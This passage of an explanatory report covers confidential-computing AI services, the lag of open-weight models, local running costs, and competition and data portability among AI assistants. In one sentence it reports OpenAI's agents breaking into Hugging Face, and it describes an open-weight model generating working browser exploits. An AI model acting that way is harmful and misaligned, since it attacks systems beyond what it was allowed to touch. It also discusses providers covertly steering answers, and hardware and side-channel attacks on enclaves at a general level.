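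Meta first used Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which lets people hold whole conversations with Meta AI that disappear by default. Quartz (2026) reports that Incognito Chat uses the Spark model, which Meta had released the month before and which is larger than the models behind the earlier features. As of October 2026, Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the program files but keeps the models and system prompts private. It records their fingerprints in a log run by the internet company Cloudflare. Anyone following the log could therefore see that Meta had changed the system prompt, but not what it had changed.

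Tinfoil allows much more inspection. It serves open-weight models such as Kimi K3, and anyone can calculate a model's fingerprint from the published weights and compare it with the attested one. The software that sends each request to a model also runs in an enclave, and its attested settings specify which weights each model name refers to. For these models, attestation shows which weights are being used, which statistical tests can only estimate. Tinfoil says that in October 2026 it replaced about a million lines of start-up software with 300, which leaves auditors far less to check.

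Most hosted AI services can still read users' queries. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI was considering encrypted chats for ChatGPT, but the company can still read ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### The cost in speed

Enclaves barely slow the arithmetic inside a GPU. Yin and Wang (2026) found that it ran at 99.8% of normal speed on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. The delay comes from moving data and commands between the main processor and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt them and copy them through a staging area. Two Blackwell systems serving a language model lost 13% to 27% of their throughput, the amount of text they can produce in a given time. A provider would need about 15% to 37% more hardware to make up for that.

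The delay that confidential computing adds depends heavily on the software and the number of simultaneous users. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the delay between tokens rose by as little as 1% on Blackwell GPUs with software adapted to enclaves. With unadapted software, it rose by about 30% on a busy system and by more than 100% with few users. Each command to the GPU took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and with few users there is less computation to hide the extra time. Training throughput fell by 18% to 32%.

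NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with these measurements as a best case. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells access to enclaves, so they had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. The slowdown adds a real expense for a free service, but Meta evidently considers it affordable for WhatsApp.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip maker, because the server never decrypts the question. In a simplified example, a user wants a server to add 20 and 15 without seeing them. The user adds a secret 7 to the first and a secret 3 to the second, and sends 27 and 18. The server returns 45, and the user subtracts 10 to get 35. Real schemes also support multiplication, which language models need, but encryption makes each operation take far more computation, and the server has to do extra work to stop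 errors from building up.

In 2024, a system called THOR, which computes on encrypted data, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with roughly 110 million weights. Later systems are probably faster, but the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and an advisor must repeat the calculation for every token it writes. Tinfoil's *Launch HN*, a May 2025 forum post by its founders, who were selling an alternative, called the method impractical for language models. But *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, also found that existing privacy techniques either made answers worse or ran several orders of magnitude slower. At a thousand times slower, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. In the group's own tests, an enclave added less than 1% to the delay for a large model with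 long inputs.

### What security researchers found

The most detailed public evidence about a deployed service comes from a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. Some would have let a malicious insider at Meta, or someone controlling the host machine, access messages while the attestation still looked valid. Another would have let someone who broke into an enclave once impersonate it indefinitely.

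Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems Trail of Bits had found completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the idea of enclaves, but expected other companies to make the same mistakes. A service without a comparable audit may therefore still contain some of these mistakes.

Attacks on the hardware are harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. It needs physical access to the machine, about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The article argues that the only defence is then the data centre's guards and locks, which are reasonable protection against most attackers. They are much weaker protection against the provider,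 which may employ the guards, or against a government that orders the provider to let government technicians in. If the machines are in another company's building, as Apple's new ones are, both companies would probably have to cooperate.

AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and AMD excludes from its scope some attacks that infer secrets from how a program uses shared hardware. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* calls hardware attacks the most credible threat to this kind of service. To reduce these risks, Meta limits which processors phones will accept and records the processors' identities in the public log.

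Some flaws can be exploited without physical access to the server. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates. Someone with administrator control of a server could exploit it, and any provider has that control. AMD released a fix, and attestation reports include the firmware version, so a user's device can refuse to connect to a machine without the fix.

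### What leaves the enclave

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not its traffic. Tinfoil can see a user's internet address, the time and size of each message, and the name of the model. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed in tests on 28 models that an observer could often tell whether an encrypted chat was about a chosen subject from the size and timing of the data alone, which an internet provider can record. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random padding to their answers. Tinfoil also pads its answers so that their size on the network doesn't follow the text, but an observer can still see when they arrive.

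NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides the IP addresses of Google's users. Under certain conditions, the leak could unmask them. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google rated the risk low because traffic from so many users creates significant noise.

Web searches reveal more, because when Meta's model needs current information, it sends a readable search query to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. One question can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query such as "sleeping pills with heart condition" reveals the subject, and a name in the query could reveal the person. Users can read the queries afterwards or turn searching off.

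### Misuse that nobody can read

The main objection to these services is that a provider that can't read conversations can't investigate abuse. OpenAI probably relied on stored conversations to connect the accounts in the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. It would have had no records to connect if its models had run in an enclave that stores nothing and users had reached them through an anonymous relay.

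A provider that can't read queries can still screen them by running its safety filters inside the enclave. Meta designed its system so that the company can't work out a filter's verdict, even from the amount of data passing between the programs. Incognito Chat can therefore refuse a request for help with a weapon without Meta learning who asked. Tinfoil learns slightly more. When its filter flags a conversation in the chat app, the company receives the flag and a conversation number linked to the user's account, but not the text or the type of violation. It doesn't filter API requests.

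Tinfoil can close an account when a filter flags a conversation, but the company can't read the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter always catches it, but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. For every dangerous conversation, the company would receive about 100 false alarms, and it could clear those users only if they chose to show their chats. Closing accounts only after several flags would help if the mistakes were random, but the same harmless user, such as a novelist who writes about poisonings, might be flagged every week.

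In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that enclaves could support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations. In principle, an enclave could also compare many accounts and release only evidence of a coordinated campaign, much as Anthropic's Clio looked for patterns in summaries. But it would have to retain conversations for days or weeks, which would reduce privacy. A government could order the provider to flag political questions. Users would have some warning if the filter were part of the attested software and someone noticed the new entry in the log.

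eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises a related objection about accountability, asking who can scrutinise an AI system when even its provider can't see what people asked. The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits needed OpenAI's logs to learn what ChatGPT had told the shooter. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* sums up the possible legal consequence as "no knowledge, no liability". WhatsApp users can export a report of their private requests and the answers, but they have to switch this on in advance, and a victim's family might never get access to the report.

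### Which powers remain

Enclaves are meant to stop the provider from seeing queries. If the hardware and software are secure, the provider can see only traffic data, web searches and any flags. A court order for conversations should then produce very little. Tinfoil expects that it could hand over account records and encrypted backups it can't decrypt. But The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* noted at the launch that no court had yet tested whether Meta's design resists a subpoena.

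A provider that cannot read queries can still change answers, though it is harder to target one person. Meta can rewrite its private system prompt to discourage sleeping pills for everyone, and only a new fingerprint would appear in the log. It would have trouble doing this to a particular journalist, because the enclave shouldn't have information that identifies the user. But one prompt can contain different rules for different groups. WhatsApp's reports list the phone's country code and language among the details of a request, so Meta could probably vary answers by country. With Tinfoil, an instruction added inside the enclave would have to appear in public code.

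The provider still chooses which models to offer, but attestation makes it much harder to secretly substitute another. For WhatsApp, this means only that Meta can't replace the approved model without a new log entry, since outsiders can't examine the model itself. With homomorphic encryption, a server could run a cheaper model on the encrypted question, and the user would need a separate proof to find out.

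None of these designs limits the power to refuse service. Tinfoil can suspend an account, and the cloud companies that supply its machines can shut those machines down. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so nobody else can keep the service running if Apple withdraws it. If Claude Fable 5 had run in an enclave in June 2026, the government's order would still have taken it offline.

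## Measurements of open-weight models and the cost of running them locally

A model on the user's own computer keeps working whatever a provider or a government decides, which no enclave can ensure. However, the model is weaker than the best hosted ones, and running it often requires an expensive machine. In most recent measurements, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best hosted ones. The models that fit on a laptop are about a year behind.

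### The best open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model available each day was level with the best model of any kind from four months earlier, on average. It scored an average of 8 points below the best model available on the same day (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

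Epoch's definition of "level" is generous. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. That figure fits the 8-point difference in scores better, since Epoch also found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Epoch's previous estimate was an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, but that period ended over a year ago.

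The newest measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match hosted models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. According to Dborin's *Prediction*, the trend line on one popular chart had implied that the gap would close by that same day. Dborin also checked 18 benchmarks and found a steady gap of just under five months, which turned out to be the more accurate prediction.

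The gap is often wider on particular skills. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

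A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks AI models can complete to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind the best hosted models, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that task length doubles every 5.5 months. The testing organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). At that pace, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

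### Why the estimates differ

The gap in points between open-weight models and the leading models depends heavily on the test. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on September 1, 2026. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points in Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to the company's page on that model. The gap had apparently grown from 3 points to 19 in under three months.

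Some of this growth is real, because Fable 5.2 was a big improvement. But Artificial Analysis had also replaced several tests with harder ones. GLM-5.3 scored 60 when it came out in August and 32 in November, although its weights hadn't changed. Neither scores nor the gaps between them can be compared across versions of the index.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because the gap a benchmark shows between models depends on its age. An old test shows no gap once all the good models pass it, while a very new test may show an enormous gap because only the latest hosted models can do it at all.

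Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may try harder to score well on public ones, so its four-month estimate may be too low. In September, Artificial Analysis tried to make such tuning harder by raising the share of its index that uses private questions or answers from 40% to 45%.

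Epoch's other reason for suspecting an underestimate is that the leading companies don't always release their best models. This matters for judging who is ahead in research, but the public can't get advice from an unreleased model.

For someone who would otherwise use ChatGPT's free plan, the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model and the model on that plan, not Fable 5.2. On the September index, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI had given free users, scored 38. Luna scored 38 only at its highest reasoning setting, which free users may not get. On these tests, the best open-weight models were ahead of what most people were using. But the index is mainly in English and gives a lot of weight to programming and office work, so it is a rough guide to the quality of personal advice.

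### Models that fit on a laptop

The models in these comparisons are far too large for a home computer. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* (a comparison of small open-weight models) scores models with 4 to 40 billion weights on a second index, the Progress Index. This index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which makes it easier to compare models that took different tests. In December 2026, the best small models were Alibaba's Qwen4 35B and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, with 300 points each. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 and Fable 5.2 had 368, so the small models trailed Fable by about twice as much as Kimi did.

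Differences of a few points on this index mean little. The small model Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 306 points on November 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and 299 in December.

Older estimates give the lag between small models and the best hosted models in months. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best hosted models within a year. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Alibaba's small models, even with reasoning switched off, scored as well as leading reasoning models had less than a year before.

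Epoch's spring 2026 data support a similar figure. The hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. The best hosted models passed that score in April 2025, between the releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) and OpenAI's o3 (about 147). The small model was therefore ten or eleven months behind, though its score could easily be off by several points, which would change that estimate by a few months.

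Some useful models are much smaller still. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model fits on the phone.

### Memory and speed

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in memory. The amount needed is

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight, but users can round the weights to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. A model with 27 billion weights then needs 13.5 GB of memory instead of 54 GB, and one with a trillion weights needs 500 GB. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, so it would need 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1,560 GB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The computer also needs memory for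 the conversation, and long documents can take up a lot of it.

The speed depends on how fast the processor can read the weights. Most large models use only some of their weights for each token. These are the active weights, and the computer has to read them again for every token it writes. The highest possible speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes of active weights

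For a model with 32 billion active weights stored at 4 bits each, a machine must read 16 GB from memory to generate each token. A machine that reads 800 GB per second can therefore generate at most 50 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the processor also has to do the calculations and read the cached data for the conversation so far.

On a laptop, a model's speed depends heavily on its number of active weights, the ones it uses for each token. Qwen4 35B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token, or 1.5 GB. A laptop that reads 250 GB per second could in theory run it at 167 tokens per second. The older Qwen3.8 27B is smaller but uses all its weights for each token, so the same laptop could run it at no more than 19 tokens per second.

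### Three machines and a subscription

The table applies these formulas to three machines. The prices are round assumptions, and a buyer should replace them with current ones. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* (a comparison of large open-weight models) provides the model sizes and scores for the two larger machines. The scores are for the models as published, and rounding to 4 bits may lower the scores.

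| | Laptop | Workstation | Small server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 256 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Bandwidth | 250 GB per second | 800 GB per second | 1,000 GB per second |
| Model | Qwen4 35B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Weights, total and active | 35 billion, 3 billion | 320 billion, 18 billion | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 160 GB | 1,400 GB |
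| Top speed, tokens per second | 167 | 89 | 19 |
| Progress Index | 300 | 314 | 337 |
| Assumed price | $2,000 | $8,000 | $60,000 |
| Price per year over four years | $500 | $2,000 | $15,000 |

A speed of 19 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but many models reason at length before they answer. If Kimi wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user would wait more than four minutes for the answer to begin. The same reasoning would take at least 56 seconds on the workstation and at least 30 seconds on the laptop.

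Over four years, ChatGPT's Go plan costs $384, at $96 a year, and the $200-a-month Pro plan costs $9,600. The workstation would cost slightly less than Pro, but its owner would get a weaker model. Every machine in the table costs far more than Go, and ChatGPT also has a free plan. Running a model locally is cheap only for someone who already owns a suitable laptop, since the model is free to download and the electricity costs very little.

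A server is harder for one person to justify. If it drew one kilowatt all day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $1,750 a year, bringing the first-year total to $16,750. Split among 100 club members or users of a small town's library, that would be about $168 each. However, the group would then be a small provider, and whoever ran the server could read the members' questions and edit the system prompt.

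### Open weights on another company's server

Most people who want a large open-weight model will find it cheaper to rent one. The Decoder reported that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Someone who asked Kimi K3 20 questions a day and got 2,000 tokens in reply to each would pay about $220 a year, plus a smaller charge for the text they sent. If the server in the table wrote answers one at a time, nonstop for a year, its output would be worth only about $9,100 at Moonshot's price. Hosting companies get more output from their hardware because they can answer many people at once each time they read the weights.

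Hosting open-weight models is already a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of the hosting companies, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same powers over its customers as OpenAI has, but its customers can switch to another host and keep using the same model. In December, Artificial Analysis listed 22 hosting services for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 30 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A customer worried about Chinese intelligence law can choose an American or European host, and one worried about an order from Washington can choose a host outside the United States. Leaving the developer's own service also removes any filter that the developer runs on its servers, as the audits of Chinese models found.

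Published weights don't guarantee a choice of host. Of the five large open-weight models with the highest Progress Index scores, three had only one listed host, the company that made the model (Tencent, Amazon or Baidu). Other companies may offer these models later if the licences allow it.

Checking hosts against the published weights, as Gao and colleagues did in 2024, has become more routine. Artificial Analysis (2026) now maintains an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it extended to more open-weight models in November. Customers who can't tell whether a host is serving a degraded version of a model can check the index, if it covers that model and host.

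### What local use changes

When people run a model locally, no provider can log their questions, secretly change the answers or cut them off. But the chats may still be on the user's disk, where police with a warrant can find them.

Biases from training stay in a model's weights. Users can retrain the model to remove a bias they have noticed. They might find other biases by examining the training data, but developers rarely publish enough about it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

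A downloaded model also doesn't learn anything new. If regulators withdraw a sleeping pill next year, the model will still describe it as available. Users can connect the model to a web search, but a search company then receives their queries about sleeping pills, much like the queries that leave WhatsApp's private service. A local copy of an encyclopedia or drug handbook avoids sending these queries, but the user has to keep it up to date.

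Users who run models locally have to wait for a developer to publish a better one. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that from January 2025 Alibaba released weights only for its less capable, smaller models. It changed course with Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, after competitors such as Moonshot and Z.ai had taken the lead in open-weight models. Competition helped users in this case, but Alibaba could stop releasing its best models again. The models people had already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind the hosted ones every month.

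Licences can restrict what people do with the weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. That condition didn't affect people who used the model at home. A stricter licence could stop other companies from hosting a model, which would hurt people who can't afford a server.

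Governments can also influence what developers publish. The four highest-scoring open-weight models on the November Intelligence Index were all Chinese, and on October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of other open-source technology. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

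The exemption protects people who use existing Chinese models, since the weights are already public. It may not cover future models, because their developers might need a licence before publishing the weights. Even a simplified procedure would let officials delay or refuse the licence. If they did, users would have to rely on weaker models from American and European developers such as Amazon, Thinking Machines and Mistral. American policy is also uncertain, because Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it, according to Mozilla.

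### Misuse of models that nobody can recall

Nobody can monitor or recall a model on a private computer, which protects criminals as well as ordinary users. Users can retrain the model to ignore its safety training. AISI warned that the shrinking gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

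An Epoch report from October 2026 shows how an attacker might use such a model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the updated browser. GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to work out how to attack browsers that didn't have the update yet. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 apiece, each needing only one click from the victim.

Real attackers are using open-weight models too. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

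The same report supports part of the case for open weights. Some attackers used resold access, so keeping all models on providers' servers wouldn't have stopped them, although a provider could have closed the accounts once it found them. The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

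Defenders can use the models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster, and says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, many of which will be slow to install any defence, whichever model it uses.

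A ban on existing open-weight models would achieve little, because only law-abiding users would give up their copies. The case against publishing a future model that could help with something worse than today's attacks is much stronger, because published weights can't be recalled. Open-weight models currently lag behind hosted ones, so defenders have a few months with each new level of hosted model before anyone can download its equal. But that lag wasn't designed as a safety measure, and no rule keeps it from shrinking. A government could require safety tests before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones so far.

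## Evidence on competition, switching and moving one's data

Most people will never run a large model at home, so their main protection against a bad provider is the ability to use a different one. They can compare answers from several advisors, and a provider that fears losing users may behave more honestly. These protections depend on how many people use more than one advisor and how easily they can leave.

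ChatGPT's share of web visits to seven large AI assistants fell from 73.1% in October 2025 to 56.6% in October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Visits in October 2026 were as concentrated as if 2.5 equal-sized firms had split them, compared with 1.8 a year earlier. Competition has therefore increased, though from a very low level.

Other measures give different shares. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts app sessions as well as web visits. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) counts daily users of apps, so someone who opens ChatGPT 20 times a day counts once. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users about their main assistant. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026)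 asked adults in general, not just users, which chatbots they ever use.

| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Daily app users in the US, April 2026 | 38.1% | About 25% | 13.1% | Apptopia |
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
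| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |

### Using several assistants

Four in five users in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different tasks. Claude, for instance, was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT about sleeping pills and Claude about a spreadsheet uses two providers without comparing their answers to the same question.

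*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Its conclusion that switching costs are negligible goes too far, because the study recruited people mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and trying a second assistant is much easier than giving up the first.

Some people compare answers from different AI tools. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, one participant gave three tools the same prompt. Another, who trained power-sector workers, kept what the answers had in common and relied on personal judgment for the rest. Four participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) checked answers on a second platform when they needed reliable information. One of them pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini and asked for supporting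 evidence. These interviews don't measure how common the habit is.

### What happened after a scandal

In late February 2026 OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that Anthropic had rejected. Users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that in the United States, uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% in a day and downloads fell 13%. Uninstalls were therefore almost four times the usual number, but they may still have been a small share of all users.

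Claude's share of daily app users in the United States rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reported that Claude's spike had cooled by April, but Statcounter counts only how often assistants send people to other websites. Visits to Claude's website kept growing, from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and 1.25 billion in October.

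A survey by Epoch AI suggests a smaller change among the whole population. The share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% in April. The increase is about 3.5 million people, and Epoch warns that it can't link the rise to any particular event from its data.

OpenAI's losses are harder to find. ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the United States fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, but it had been falling before the contract. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), marketing professor Daniel McCarthy said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately after the contract. New users may have replaced those who left, and many people probably added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

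The protest still had an effect. Within days Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and announced an amendment to rule out using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Leaving and complaining, which Hirschman called exit and voice, worked together here, and it helped that the contract was widely known.

The earlier example of covert steering assumed that 5% of users would leave a provider that was caught. OpenAI's net loss of users worldwide was apparently smaller than that, but users might react more strongly to secretly slanted medical advice than to a military contract.

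The loss of a model seems to have mattered even less. Claude's monthly web visits stayed between 947 million and 1.01 billion from May to September 2026, although Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days in June. However, users still had older Claude models, and a short dip might not show in monthly totals.

The evidence on price is indirect. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, for May to September 2025. Models with unpublished weights processed about 80% of the tokens there, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, while open-weight models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. The paper attributes the premium partly to the cost of switching. But switching models on OpenRouter is easy, so its customers, many of them developers, may have paid more for the better performance.

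### What keeps users where they are

A participant in *One Is Not Enough* kept using Gemini for his hobbies because its memory already included that he was "crazy about birds". He could have spent a day teaching Claude the same things, but found the idea "too annoying". Switching gets harder as an assistant's memory of past conversations grows. Connected calendars, email and health records also make it harder, because the user has to connect each one again.

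The phone people own influences which assistant they start with. Among people who use dedicated AI platforms, 73% of Android owners use Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone owners, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. PYMNTS attributes the gap mostly to Google's default placement on Android, though people who buy Android phones may also like Google more. A browser with one company's assistant built in can have a similar effect.

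People may stay with a provider out of habit. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come from a competitor. Familiarity could explain this, but so could selection, because people who disliked ChatGPT had more reason to leave it and so drop out of the comparison.

### Moving a memory

ChatGPT and Claude let users export their conversations from the settings. ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file with a readable web page and a JSON file, a text format that other software can process. Gemini users can download a copy of their activity through Google's Takeout service. These files preserve what people wrote, but they have no effect on a new assistant until someone imports them.

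Anthropic's import tool moves a summary instead. It supplies a prompt for getting the old assistant to list everything it remembers about the user. The user pastes the list into Claude, which turns it into memories. Google added a similar tool to Gemini in 2026 and also lets users upload exported chats. Someone moving to ChatGPT can paste such a list into a conversation and ask ChatGPT to remember it.

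The summary is plain text, so users can read it and delete anything they don't want to pass on. But the old assistant writes it from whatever it can retrieve, and may leave out a heart condition the user mentioned only once. Anthropic has called its import feature experimental and warned that Claude may not keep every detail. The summary doesn't transfer connected accounts, customised assistants or conclusions the provider has drawn about the user, such as an estimated age. The provider losing the customer controls the model that writes the summary, and has little reason to make the summary thorough.

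### Legal rights and common formats

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive personal data they gave a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". They can pass it to another company, and the first company must send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret it as covering data a company observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers. A user's messages are therefore covered, but a memory that ChatGPT wrote about the user may not be. Users can request a copy of such inferences under Article 15, which has weaker rules on format. Neither article requires the new provider to accept the file.

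The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to give users free, continuous access to the data those users provide or generate. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but by early 2026 the Commission had not designated any AI advisor. It was relying instead on Google's existing obligations under the Act. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and on whether chatbot providers may receive Google's search data. The American search remedies also address access to search data for chatbot providers.

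Common formats would make these rights more useful. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit organisation backed by Google, Apple and Meta, builds tools for moving data directly between services and has worked on extending this to AI. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, gives assistants a standard way to connect to outside tools and files. With it, people could keep notes about themselves in one place and connect them to any assistant. However, it doesn't specify a format for memories, so each provider can still store them in its own way.

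Easier data transfers let users leave sooner, which gives providers more reason to treat them well. But easier transfers also spread sensitive data. After a move, two companies hold the user's medical history unless the user deletes the first copy. The export file on the user's laptop is a third copy, readable by anyone with access to it. The file may describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to any transfer. A scammer could also trick someone into exporting years of conversations to a fake assistant.

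These risks justify safeguards, such as checking who receives the data and letting users choose which memories to send. They are a weak reason to refuse transfers altogether, because a provider that refuses also benefits from keeping the customer.

### When rivals make the same mistakes

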